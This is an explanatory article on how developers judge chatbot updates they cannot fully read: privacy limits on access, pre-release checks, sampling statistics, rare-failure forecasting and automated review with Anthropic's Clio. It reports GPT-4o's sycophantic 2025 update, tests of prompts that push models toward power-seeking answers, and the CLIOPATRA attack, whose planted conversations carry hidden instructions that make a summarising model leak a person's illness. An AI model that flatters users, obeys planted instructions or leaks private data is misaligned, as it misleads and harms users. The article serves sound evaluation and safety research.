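# Judging whether a widely used chatbot has improved when its conversations cannot all be read

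## What is being judged, and why can nobody read all of it?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Another is Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a reply piece by piece. The companies change these products often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after launching it in May 2024. An update often combined many smaller adjustments. Each time, someone had to judge whether the new version was better than the one people were already using.

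The natural way to find out whether a chatbot has improved would be to read a great many of its conversations. Developers can read only a small fraction, because there are too many and privacy rules prevent staff from reading most of them. They rely on substitutes instead, and how far a claim of improvement can be trusted depends on how good those substitutes are.

Some terms are needed throughout:

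- The *log* is the stored record of all conversations between a deployed chatbot and its users.
- A *transcript* is the text of one conversation, real or invented. A *turn* is one message by the user or one reply by the model.
- The *sampling frame* is the set of conversations from which a developer can draw a sample, after exclusions.
- *Prevalence* is the share of turns or conversations in which a given behaviour occurs.
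- A *grader* is a language model with instructions to label or score transcripts by a written criterion.
- A *regression* is a change that makes the product worse in some respect, whatever it does elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of reading

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) repeats the figure for early December. It counts people, so one has to assume something about how much they talk. Suppose each user has a single conversation a week, and a reviewer reads 500 conversations a week. That is 100 per working day, or a little under five minutes each. Then

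1,200,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,400,000

full-time reviewers would be needed to read everything once.

An estimate of one conversation per user per week is almost certainly too low. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports that, according to OpenAI, users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, up from 1 billion in December 2024. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the same count and about 700 million weekly users, or 25 messages per user per week. If that rate still held at 1.2 billion users, people would now be sending about 30 billion messages a week and getting roughly as many replies. The rate may have risen or fallen since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start,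 but a service that gains 200 million users in two months also has many beginners.

The reviewers would also need to read many languages. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, and the languages with at least a million active users include Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese.

Even a small sample can be too much for a team to read easily. For part of that adoption study, OpenAI worked from 0.1% of the accounts opened in a certain period and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into fixed categories, to assign the messages to 53 types of use. For people to read the same fraction of 1.2 billion weekly conversations, a team would need 2,400 reviewers, each reading 500 a week. Rare failures are even harder to find. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million would occur 1,200 times a week on the one-conversation assumption, but a single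 reviewer would expect to see it about once in 38 years.

Even reading every conversation in the log would not show whether the new version is better. The log contains only replies from the version now in use, because nobody has talked to the new one yet. A team could learn from it how good the current chatbot is and what people ask of it, but not how the new version would reply.

### Who may open a conversation

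Privacy restricts reading in three ways: through the user's consent, through limits on staff access, and through the removal of identifying details.

Consent is the first limit on which conversations OpenAI can use for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. It does not train on "temporary" chats, which a user can choose to keep out of the history, and by default it does not train on anything from business customers. However, if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training. The opted-out users' conversations that become available this way are therefore only those in which the user chose to rate a reply.

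Staff access is a separate matter from training, though the two overlap. OpenAI's help page on consumer data gives four reasons for which authorised staff and contractors may open user content:

1. to investigate abuse or a security incident;
2. to help a user who asks for support, or to troubleshoot problems with the product;
3. to handle legal matters;
4. to improve model performance, unless the user has opted out.

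The company grants access on a need-to-know basis and logs every instance. Deciding whether a new model is better falls most naturally under the fourth reason for access, which users can switch off. The sampling frame for a quality review therefore probably leaves out everyone who has opted out, along with temporary chats and most business use. Those conversations may not resemble the rest.

Anthropic's rules are broadly similar. *Clio* (2024), a paper on the company's tool for studying how people use Claude in aggregate, notes that a small number of employees can access conversation data for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that when users complained of worse replies in August 2025, the company's privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find or reproduce the faults,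 especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

De-identification, the removal of details that tie a text to a person, loosens the restriction somewhat. In its privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to use de-identified data to analyse and improve its services, and promises not to try to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. But a conversation can still reveal a good deal about its writer after the name is removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies this risk by having a language model predict three demographic attributes from people's ChatGPT conversations. Because deleting names may not make the text anonymous, users' privacy depends partly on the company keeping its promise.

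A developer can also have software read the conversations instead of people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers, with no human review, to analyze the conversations of heavy users and of a randomly chosen comparison group. This protects users' privacy, but anyone relying on the results has to trust the classifiers instead of human readers.

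### Three kinds of change

"A new version" can mean three quite different things, and a check that suits one may be useless for another.

The deepest change is to retrain the model. OpenAI outlines how it does this for ChatGPT. It takes a base model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Retraining can change how the model handles any subject, including ones nobody had in mind. Adjustments also interact. OpenAI tests many of them separately before combining them, and it suspects that several that had looked beneficial alone helped, in combination,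 to make the GPT-4o update of April 2025 sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

A lighter change is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and the user normally does not see. The edit takes effect quickly and does not change the trained model. In April 2025 OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften its new model's behaviour, whereas restoring the previous model, which it began on the Monday, took about 24 hours. A quick edit is not necessarily easy to judge. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic as saying that the way to develop a system prompt is to write the tests first and then find a prompt that passes them. If that is right, the quality of the tests limits the quality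 of the prompt.

The last kind of change touches neither the model nor its instructions. It alters the software and machines that serve the model to users. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and in August and early September 2025 three faults in this machinery made replies worse:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
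- New code for choosing the next token (the small unit of text in which a model writes) exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug could make the most probable token drop out of consideration.

Faults like these vary over time and between users. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. After a routine change to how the servers shared their load, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, some people had a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing. Comparing old and new models in a laboratory could not have caught this, because there was no new model.

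### The checks before a release

The fullest public description of how a company decides is the one OpenAI gave in May 2025. It had four groups of checks.

*Offline evaluations* are tests on fixed sets of prompts, without live users. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company calls them a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. Offline evaluations can be repeated, but they can measure only what someone thought to include in the set.

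Experts then spot-check each new model before launch. Experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to it to notice what the other checks miss. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". A *vibe check* is an informal judgement of a model, made by talking to it or reading its replies without a fixed scoring rule. The testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, but the company acknowledges that taste plays a part.

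Safety evaluations test whether the model meets a minimum standard, and some can block a launch. In May 2025, the ones that could do so mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (stating invented facts with confidence) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it also tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

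The last check is a small *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, which reply users prefer when they see two side by side, and patterns of use. Only this check, of the four, involves ordinary users with their own purposes, and its results are totals and averages. It comes after the safety checks because it exposes real people to the new model.

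Lambert, who writes about model training from outside OpenAI, considers this standard practice and estimates that it yields hundreds of separate signals. Anthropic's account of September 2025 supports him on the first point, since its own validation relied on benchmarks (standard public or private tests), safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a first release to small "canary" groups. Both companies announced changes afterwards. OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch even when the A/B test looked good, and would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that actually serve users, where its three faults had been. These were statements of intent, and a promise to give qualitative evidence more weight leaves open how much it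 should get in a particular dispute.

### Better in what respect?

The checks can disagree because they measure different things. OpenAI's list of what it tries to reward includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One can also ask whether the chatbot is good for a person who uses it for months, which the list does not name.

A user who feels well might ask a chatbot whether she can stop taking a prescribed medicine. A warm reply that congratulates her on her recovery may earn a thumbs up. The correct reply is less welcome and may include advice to see her doctor first. A refusal to discuss medicines would be safe in a narrow sense but useless to her. None of these replies is best in every respect, and a team choosing between two models is making this kind of choice many millions of times.

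Some evidence suggests that being liked can conflict with being right. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Lambert cites a suggestion by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Usage is just as ambiguous. A user who sends more messages may be getting more done, or may be asking again because the first answer failed.

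Effects that develop over months are the hardest to see before a launch because they have not had time to appear. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* examined them by linking heavy users' survey answers to what the classifiers had detected in their conversations. Such research requires people who already use the product, and a team with a release date cannot wait for a new study each time.

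Even with a single meaning of "better", evaluators have to average over very different uses. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression are relatively small. The mix also varies by setting and country. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside work, and messages that involve images and other media make up 7.8% of messages overall but more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia.

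The overall change in quality is the sum of *w* × *d* over all types of use, where *w* is the share of conversations that belong to a type and *d* is the change in quality on that type. Suppose, for illustration, that an update improves 98% of conversations by 1 point on some scale and worsens the other 2%, all of them about personal troubles, by 20 points. The overall change is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58, so the update is an improvement on average. At one conversation per user per week, the 2% that got worse comes to 24 million conversations a week.

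Lambert raises the same possibility about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which might have been a far better assistant for most purposes but unfit for personal reflection. Whether such a model counts as better depends on how much weight the 2% should carry, and that weight can't be measured. The mix of uses also changes. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

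## What can a sample of conversations show?

A team that cannot read the whole log can read a random sample of it. In a simple random sample, every conversation in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection, so the result does not depend on which conversations attracted a reviewer's attention. Suppose a team reads 1,000 conversations chosen this way and finds that the chatbot gave wrong information in 20 of them. The team's best estimate is that the chatbot gave wrong information in 2% of all conversations in the frame. Another sample of 1,000 would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the team needs to know how much the figure is likely to vary between samples before it can interpret the 2%.

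### Why the size of the log hardly matters

Statisticians measure this variation by the *standard error*, which for a share is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of conversations in the sample. Here it comes to √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the team can put the prevalence between roughly 1.1% and 2.9%. Because *n* stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as much reading. With 10,000 conversations, the range would still run from 1.7% to 2.3%.

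This formula does not include the size of the log, which matters only through a correction that multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the number of conversations in the log. For 1,000 readings, the correction is 0.95 if the log holds 10,000 conversations and 0.9999996 if it holds 1.2 billion. A sample of 1,000 is therefore almost as precise for the larger log as for the smaller one.

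Even that small correction may be inappropriate, because a team usually wants to know how the chatbot will do next week, and last week's log is itself only a sample of what people might ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly treats test questions as draws from an unseen, infinitely large population, and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Many evaluators do not report it, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations. Models choose their words partly at random, so scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

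### Rare failures

A fault that affects 2% of conversations will turn up in any sizeable sample, but many of the faults that worry developers most are much rarer. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* are clean.

The same expression shows the limits of what a sample with no failures can prove. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence the reviewer can rule out rates above 1% but not lower ones. More generally, when *n* readings turn up no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion conversations a week, finding no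 failures in 300 is compatible with almost 12 million failures a week.

A team needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. A reviewer who reads 500 a week would take 60 weeks to read them. A single sighting would also leave the failure rate very uncertain, since the exact 95% interval for one case in 30,000 runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. The interval narrows only slowly, relative to the rate, as the count grows. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 outputs from one model, and the corresponding interval is 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000.

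These calculations assume that the reader recognises every failure. If a person or a grader catches only half of them, 300 apparently clean transcripts are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%. A team may also want to see a new kind of fault several times before concluding that it is real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues required ten sightings in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which put their detection limit near 0.003% for about 700,000 sampled replies.

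### Telling two versions apart

A comparison needs more reading than a single estimate, because both versions' results contain sampling error. The team can make two mistakes. It can see a difference where there is none, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of this (the *significance level*). It can also miss a real difference. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. With these two settings, the number of conversations needed per version is approximately

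*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 conversations per version, or 15 weeks of reading for one person, even though the worse version fails half as often again. Telling 2.0% from 2.1% takes about 315,000 per version. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, that difference of a tenth of a point amounts to 1.2 million extra failures.

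Reviewers can get more out of each reading by comparing replies in pairs. They see what the old and new versions said to the same message, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. If the versions are equally good, the choices should split about evenly. The number of pairs needed depends on how lopsided the true preference is:

| True preference | Pairs needed, without ties |
|---|---|
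| 70 to 30 | about 47 |
| 60 to 40 | about 194 |
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |
| 52 to 48 | about 4,900 |

A careful person might manage fifty paired readings in a day, but that sample will reliably detect only a preference of about 70 to 30 or stronger. One version has to win at least 33 of the 50 for the result to be statistically significant. If users would prefer the new version 60 to 40, a considerable improvement, it has only about a 24% chance of winning that many.

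Pairing also helps when reviewers give each reply a score. Some messages are hard for any model, so a version that happens to get more of them could look worse. When both versions answer the same messages, much of that effect cancels out. The variance of the difference (its standard error squared) is the sum of the two versions' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much their scores rise and fall together. In Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, pairing reduces the variance by a third. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful. The log holds only one version's reply to each message, so the team has to generate the other's.

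If a team can regenerate replies, it can sample several per message and average their scores. This reduces the effect of random variation in the model's wording, but not the effect of which messages happened to be sampled. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers would help little, and the team would do better to add questions.

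A team that checks many behaviours at once will find some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the update changed nothing. Counting which version wins more comparisons does not solve the problem. In an example Miller invented, one model leads by about three points on a coding test and on a multilingual mathematics test, while another leads by 2.5 points on a larger mathematics test. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant. The coding test has just 164 questions, and the multilingual test has 250 problems in ten versions each.

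### Many turns from the same user

Those repeated problems show a difficulty likely to be common in chat logs. The formulas above treat each reading as independent, but turns from the same user tend to resemble one another. Someone who writes in Uzbek, or spends a week asking about one medicine, may get mostly good replies or mostly bad ones. The same may be true of users whose messages Anthropic's system kept sending to the same faulty server in August 2025. Twenty-five turns from one such person contain less information than 25 turns from different people.

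The *design effect* measures how much is lost:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of turns from each user, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between turns by the same user. The correlation is 0 if a user's turns are no more alike than turns by different users, and 1 if each user's turns either all succeed or all fail. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative. Suppose a team reads 10,000 turns, 25 from each of 400 users. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the sample is equivalent to about 2,900 independent turns. If *ρ* is 1, the sample is equivalent to only 400, one for each user.

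Miller measured the loss of precision on standard tests using Anthropic's models. His method adds up how far the scores within each group depart together from the average, so it doesn't have to assume one value of *ρ*. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In the design-effect formula, that corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.5. The error almost doubled on the multilingual mathematics test but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. These tests are not chat logs, and a team would have to estimate *ρ* separately for each behaviour it tracks, but the results show that the ordinary formula can be badly wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60%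 too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

Drawing users first and reading one turn from each avoids the problem, but it changes what the team is measuring. Someone who sends 200 messages a week has as much influence on a sample of users as someone who sends two, but a hundred times as much on a sample of turns. The unit also affects the failure rate. If 1% of replies fail independently, a conversation with ten replies has a 9.6% chance of containing a failure. If failures cluster, fewer conversations contain one, but those that do have more failures each. A reported failure rate of 1% is therefore incomplete without its unit, whether turns, conversations or users.

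### Reading more of what matters

Giving every conversation an equal chance of selection is often inefficient. If 2% of conversations concern personal troubles, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, too few to detect anything but a severe problem. In a *stratified sample*, the team divides the log into groups, samples each one separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the log.

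Suppose the log has 1 million conversations, of which 20,000 are about personal troubles. The team reads 500 from that group and 500 from the other 980,000:

| Group | In the log | Read | Failures found | Weight of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal troubles | 20,000 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 40 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 1,960 |

Pooling the readings gives 55 failures in 1,000, or 5.5%, which is far too high because the team deliberately read a larger share of the troublesome conversations. To correct for this, the team multiplies each failure by its weight, the number of conversations that the reading represents. The total is 50 × 40 + 5 × 1,960 = 11,800 failures in 1 million conversations, or 1.18%.

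Reading 500 personal conversations instead of 20 cuts the team's standard error for that group from 6.7 points to 1.3. But the standard error for the whole log rises from 0.34 to 0.44 points, because half the reading went to 2% of the conversations. One missed failure among the other 98% would change the overall estimate by almost 0.2 points. How to divide the reading depends on whether the team cares more about the average or the group at risk.

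A program would normally do the sorting, and it may put some conversations in the wrong group. These errors make the method less efficient, but they do not bias the overall estimate as long as the team knows how many conversations the program put in each group and samples randomly within each group.

*Importance sampling* extends the idea from a few groups to individual cases. The team samples from a distribution in which the event of interest is more common. To correct for this, it weights each result by its true probability divided by the probability with which the team drew it. The method also works for a model's replies to a single message. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, so that a thousand samples would probably contain none. If a deliberately altered copy gives that reply once in ten attempts, a thousand samples from the copy should contain about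 100. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 of a reply, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's correct rate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such altered copies for five models. They compared each model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and used the difference to push the model towards unsafe replies. To keep the weights manageable, they could keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

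Their brute-force results also show that a single reply to each message can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, but complied at least once with 74% when it replied 10,000 times to each. Ordinary paraphrases could also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. It also needs a reliable way to recognise a harmful reply, and Angell and colleagues used automated judges, which can make mistakes. Most importantly for a chatbot's developer, they tested the method on chosen messages and left estimating rates in ordinary use to future work. Williams and colleagues likewise mention weighted oversampling only as a possible addition to later versions of their method.

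### Conversations missing from the frame

Weights can correct for unequal chances of selection only if every conversation had some chance of being selected. If the sampling frame excludes opted-out users, temporary chats and business customers, reading more conversations from within it will not show how the chatbot performs in those cases. Conversations with attachments can also be missing for technical reasons, as they were for Williams and colleagues.

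The resulting error is easy to write down:

error = share missing × (failure rate among the missing − failure rate in the frame)

Suppose the team cannot sample 30% of conversations, and the chatbot fails in 4% of those but only 2% of the rest. The true overall rate is 2.6%, so the team's estimate will be about 0.6 points too low. With 1,000 readings, its 95% range is roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, which still includes the true rate. With 100,000 readings, the range narrows to 1.9% to 2.1% and excludes the true rate, because a larger sample doesn't correct for the missing conversations.

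The team cannot calculate this error from the sample, because it does not know the failure rate among the missing conversations. Without assumptions about them, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if none of them fail, to 31.4%, if all of them do. The team can narrow the range by weighting the sample on traits it knows for everyone, perhaps language or type of account. But this works only if, say, Portuguese speakers who opted out resemble those who did not. That may not hold, since people may well use temporary chats for subjects they do not want on record.

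Comparing versions within the same frame removes some of the bias, since the same conversations are missing for both. Bias remains if the update affects the missing conversations differently from those in the frame. For example, an update that improves coding help but worsens replies about personal troubles will look better than it is if the frame contains too few personal conversations.

There is some evidence of how much error a poor sampling frame adds. Williams and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, using either recent ChatGPT conversations or 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access in return for sharing their chats. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. The public data were still informative, but the large sample did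 not make up for the conversations being older and coming from different people.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

The rule of three limits how common an unseen failure can be, but it does not help a team decide whether the failure will occur once in a million conversations or never. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn more from a sample with no failures by measuring how close each message came to causing one.

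They start from a message's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two messages may both have received safe replies, although one had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad reply and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance. The method uses *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and has four steps:

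1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every message in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, these points will lie near a straight line.
4. Fit the line and extend it to the number of messages expected after release.

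Suppose, for example, that the riskiest message in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter. If the straight line continues, every further tenfold increase in the number of messages reduces −log *p* by a quarter of its current value. The riskiest message in 10,000 would have a 0.6% chance, the riskiest in 100,000 a 2% chance, and the riskiest in a million a 5% chance.

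Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the bell curve. Its forecasts were usually useful, coming within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Because the probabilities were small, even large errors of this kind changed them by less than 0.02 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases,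 compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is a convenient substitute for the real question. A harmful answer can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each message and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one message would have more than an even chance of producing that information. Another experiment tested whether any of a large set of system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was much smaller, 0.14 against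 0.18, when no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most needed.

This falls well short of forecasting for a popular chatbot. The messages were artificial, and the test set and the supposed deployment came from the same source. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 messages to a week of 1.2 billion conversations would take six. The line also depends on only ten points, so a few unusual messages can change its slope.

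Angell and colleagues address the problem of the substitute sentence by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any reply that a judge considers harmful. These estimates can go into the same kind of forecast. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst results on the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the forecast covered little more than twice as many requests as it was based on. The set also contained only 309 distinct requests, each paraphrased 25 times. If the researchers divided it paraphrase by paraphrase, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the larger part had other versions of itself in the smaller one.

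The method has done worse on real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 messages for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

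Their analysis divides the error into three parts. Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. The true relationship may also curve beyond the data, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third part arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of message that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were adversarial. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, whereas a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line was then fitted only to ordinary prompts, although the adversarial ones caused the worst failures. Jones and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because all their requests about each substance came from a single set of instructions.

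Error bars may not reflect these problems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* also extrapolates failure rates, and its plotted uncertainty bands widen with distance from the data but do not include uncertainty about curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common messages reveals little about its behaviour on a rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed.

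Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic WildChat messages, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. But training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure, since a model might learn to put the offensive word later in its reply. They therefore recommend testing the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

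## Can software read the conversations that people cannot?

A team may lack the staff to read even a well-drawn sample, or the right to open it. A language model can read the conversations cheaply instead. *Clio* estimates that processing 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each costs about $49 in 2024 prices. At that rate, a company could process 1.2 billion conversations for roughly $590,000. The same work would occupy 2.4 million human reviewers for a week.

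It is harder to establish whether the model reads conversations correctly, and how much its mistakes matter depends on the task. A team can tolerate some false leads when it is looking for unforeseen problems, but mistakes matter more when it is measuring how often a known problem occurs, because every mistake is included in the figure.

### Finding unexpected patterns

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, for discovery. The tool works in six steps:

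1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then gathers neighbouring answers into groups, sometimes thousands of them.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
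4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could identify a person or a small organisation.
6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad categories down to narrow ones.

Analysts see descriptions and counts but not conversations. The exception is safety investigations, for which Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

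Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes in its own safety filters. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared its ratings with the filters' decisions, group by group. The two mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71) but differed on some groups. The filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a topic that a team writing a list of things to test would probably not have thought to include.

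Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Long conversations on several topics caused most of the errors. In the groups the staff reviewed, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong. The researchers also ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% in the correct category out of 20. It categorised 84% correctly in a second set, about unethical or harmful subjects. Claude had written these conversations, so their topics may have been easier to recognise than those of real ones.

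### Can someone get private details out?

Anthropic tested the privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations by having a model rate how identifiable the text was at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The figure fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and the model found no private information in the group descriptions that analysts would see.

This test covered accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to cause one deliberately in a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 nearly identical ones that mention those details. The group reaches 50 only if the target's conversation joins it, and the planted text contains hidden instructions for the summarising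 model to reveal the illness. The attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target conversations, and was almost never wrong in concluding that an attack had succeeded. The attack worked on fewer targets when Clio was processing more conversations.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Later in 2026 it let three outside research groups commission studies with the tool, and it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results alone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that after two weeks the specialists had identified nobody, although they had linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, because an attacker would not know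 a study's question or dates and most of the planted conversations would not be in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

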